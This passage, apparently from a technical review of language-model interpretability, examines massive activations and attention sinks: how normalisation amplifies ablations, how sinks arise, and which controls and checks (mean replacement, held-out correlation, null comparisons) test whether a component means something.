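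A control that set the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. This is weak evidence, since changing 0.2 to zero makes little difference. Replacing activations with the mean is a much better control.

Zeroing massive entries removes a constant, but it also enlarges the other entries after normalisation. Suppose a first token's vector has 4,096 entries, two of which are 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest 0.5 or −0.5. The normalisation step before the next layer divides every entry by their root-mean-square, which is about 46. The ordinary entries shrink to about 0.01, and two such vectors from different texts have a cosine of about 0.9999. If we set the two massive entries to zero, the root-mean-square falls to 0.5 and the ordinary entries become 1 or −1, so the next layer receives them at about 90 times their usual size.

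This may be one reason Timkey and van Schijndel found so little effect. They zeroed coordinates late in the network, after normalisation, so the other entries kept their usual size. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) instead suppressed GPT-2's three massive coordinates throughout the network, and the prediction loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3. Suppressing random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18.

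In a similarity matrix of tokens, the tokens with massive activations form a small block with cosines near 1. These tokens are too few to explain average cosines of 0.99 between randomly chosen tokens. Large coordinates could produce averages that high only if they were large at most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates that are often large across many tokens in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

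### How massive activations create attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and much of the weight often goes to an attention sink, usually the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how massive activations lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models.

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a particular trigger direction.
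2. One or two early feed-forward layers write huge values at a few coordinates when a vector points along that direction. The values grow with the square of the vector's component in the trigger direction.
3. Skip connections carry the values forward until a late layer adds values of the opposite sign.
4. In between, normalisation makes all the affected tokens nearly identical. Their keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token attracts, are therefore nearly the same in every text, and many heads give them most of their weight.

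Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. In every model, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the input. They found that a single coordinate in the input to the feed-forward layer switches these activations on or off.

A head takes almost the same output from the sink for every token that attends to it, so the sink gives the head a constant output. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by training a GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, which can supply the constant directly. The model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations.

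Later experiments separated sinks from massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

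The sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, stayed high even when the massive activations had nearly disappeared. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot. Changing how the layers' outputs accumulate cut the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while the attention going to sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that some learned gates on the attention output removed both the sinks and the massive activations with little effect on perplexity.

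Language modelling requires neither massive activations nor attention sinks, though a model trained with massive activations may fail when they are removed. Removing a component from a trained network shows whether that network depends on it, while training a network without the component shows whether the task requires it. The image classifiers trained with a penalty on their dominant component provide the second kind of evidence, since they still learned the task.

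In Li's experiment, suppressing the three massive coordinates weakened the attention sink in only one of three models. The average attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, stayed at 0.55 in GPT-2, and rose from 0.64 to 0.71 in Pythia-410M. The loss increased sharply in all three, so GPT-2 and Pythia apparently depend on these coordinates for something other than the sink. The experiment used only eight texts, but the differences are large.

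The strength of the intervention can also matter. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing sinks made models worse, while moderately weakening them made models better.

### Why networks develop them

Attention can't fully explain massive activations, because Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026) found them in networks with no attention layers, including a ResNet-18. They propose that the large values move a vector away from the points where neurons switch on or off, so that small changes to the input have less effect. In a small GPT, zeroing the four largest activations cut the share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random activations cut it to 57%. But zeroing the largest four also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%,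 and random activations are far smaller, so the comparison doesn't show whether robustness fell because of the role these coordinates play or because the change was so large.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) show how much a better-matched control can change the conclusion. In a 51-million-parameter model, they found that training regulated the overall size of a vector, although their first control had suggested that it specifically regulated the largest coordinate. Training shrank that coordinate back after they artificially enlarged it, and a small random coordinate showed much less of this effect. But when they enlarged the top 16 coordinates together, by an amount that changed the vector's root-mean-square equally, training removed 71% of the excess, compared with 73% for the single coordinate.

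A sink's large vector affects learning because normalisation divides the gradient flowing back to a token by the root-mean-square of that token's vector. A sink receives gradients from every token that attends to it, so its size may protect it from excessive updates. This explanation is compatible with the one about robustness, and neither rules out the sink's role as a bias.

### Checks for interpreting a component

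The checks below are worth running before saying that a component represents something. They test different things, and a component can pass some and fail others.

| Check | What passing shows | What failing shows |
|---|---|---|
| It recurs in new samples of inputs | It is not an accident of the sample | There is nothing stable to interpret yet |
| It recurs in new training runs | The data, task or architecture tends to produce it | It may be an accident of training, but still real in this network |
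| It correlates with a named property on held-out inputs | It contains information about that property | The name is wrong, or too broad |
| It exceeds the null comparisons | What the null data preserve can't explain it | They may explain it fully, though the network may still depend on it |
| Changing it has the predicted effect | Later layers use it in roughly that way | They don't use it, something else compensates, or the prediction was wrong |

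To test whether a component is stable, one can compute it from two random halves of the inputs and compare the directions (or the planes they span, if two eigenvalues are nearly equal). Across training runs, the comparison should use the component's pattern over the same inputs instead. McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest coordinates at the sink stayed the same across ten unrelated texts, but that three training runs of Pythia-410M shared none of these coordinates. Comparing the runs coordinate by coordinate would suggest that nothing recurs, even though a few large coordinates play the same role in each run.

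Stability says little about content. Massive activations are extremely stable because they are nearly constant.

To test whether a component correlates with a property, researchers should choose the property and how to measure it before looking at the test inputs, and take those inputs from a different source. They should also check whether simpler properties, such as length, position or word frequency, predict the component better. If a component seems to represent formality but word frequency predicts it equally well, the evidence for formality is weak. Even a strong correlation shows only that the component contains the information, since later layers may not use it.

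An untrained network with random ReLU layers also has a shared mean direction, so we shouldn't interpret this direction as something a trained network learned about its inputs. But the trained network could still rely on it as a bias, so removing it may impair the network.

Let v be the unit vector along the component's direction in activation space. The amount of the component in an activation vector h is h·v, which we can replace in several ways.

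- *With zero.* This removes both the constant part and the differences between inputs.
- *With its average.* This removes only the differences. If zeroing does damage and averaging does not, the network needs the constant, as with massive activations.
- *With the amount from another input.* This tests the content directly. If the component represents topic, giving a text about cooking the amount from a text about football should make football words more likely and leave the grammar intact.

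If a component is replaced with its average, that average has to come from comparable tokens. LLaMA2-7B's largest activation averages 2,557 at the first token. In a 512-token text where that coordinate is near zero at every other token, its average over all tokens would be about 5, so replacing the first token's value with this average would be almost the same as zeroing it.

A good control is to change the vector by the same amount in another direction and measure how the vector's length changes. Testing several layers and removal strengths also helps, because the effects of removing dominant coordinates and attention sinks depended on both. If removing a component has no effect, other parts of the network may be compensating, especially if the network has been retrained, as in Ettori's experiment with BERT.

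### Why variance explained is not enough

We can't answer any of these questions from the share of variance that a component explains. That share is calculated from the eigenvalues of one set of vectors, without using a second sample, a named property, null data or a later layer.

A token's share of the sum of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues also depends on scaling, as with the dominant images in image classifiers. In a text of 512 tokens, a first token like the one in the example above contributes 94% of the sum if all the other tokens' entries are 0.5 or −0.5, but only 0.2% once every vector is scaled to length one. The damage from zeroing the massive entries is the same either way. Earlier work that Fahradyan and colleagues summarise attributes the low entropy of language models' middle layers to one token's length dominating the matrix.

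A component's size can change greatly during training without a matching change in performance. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled, from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.4.
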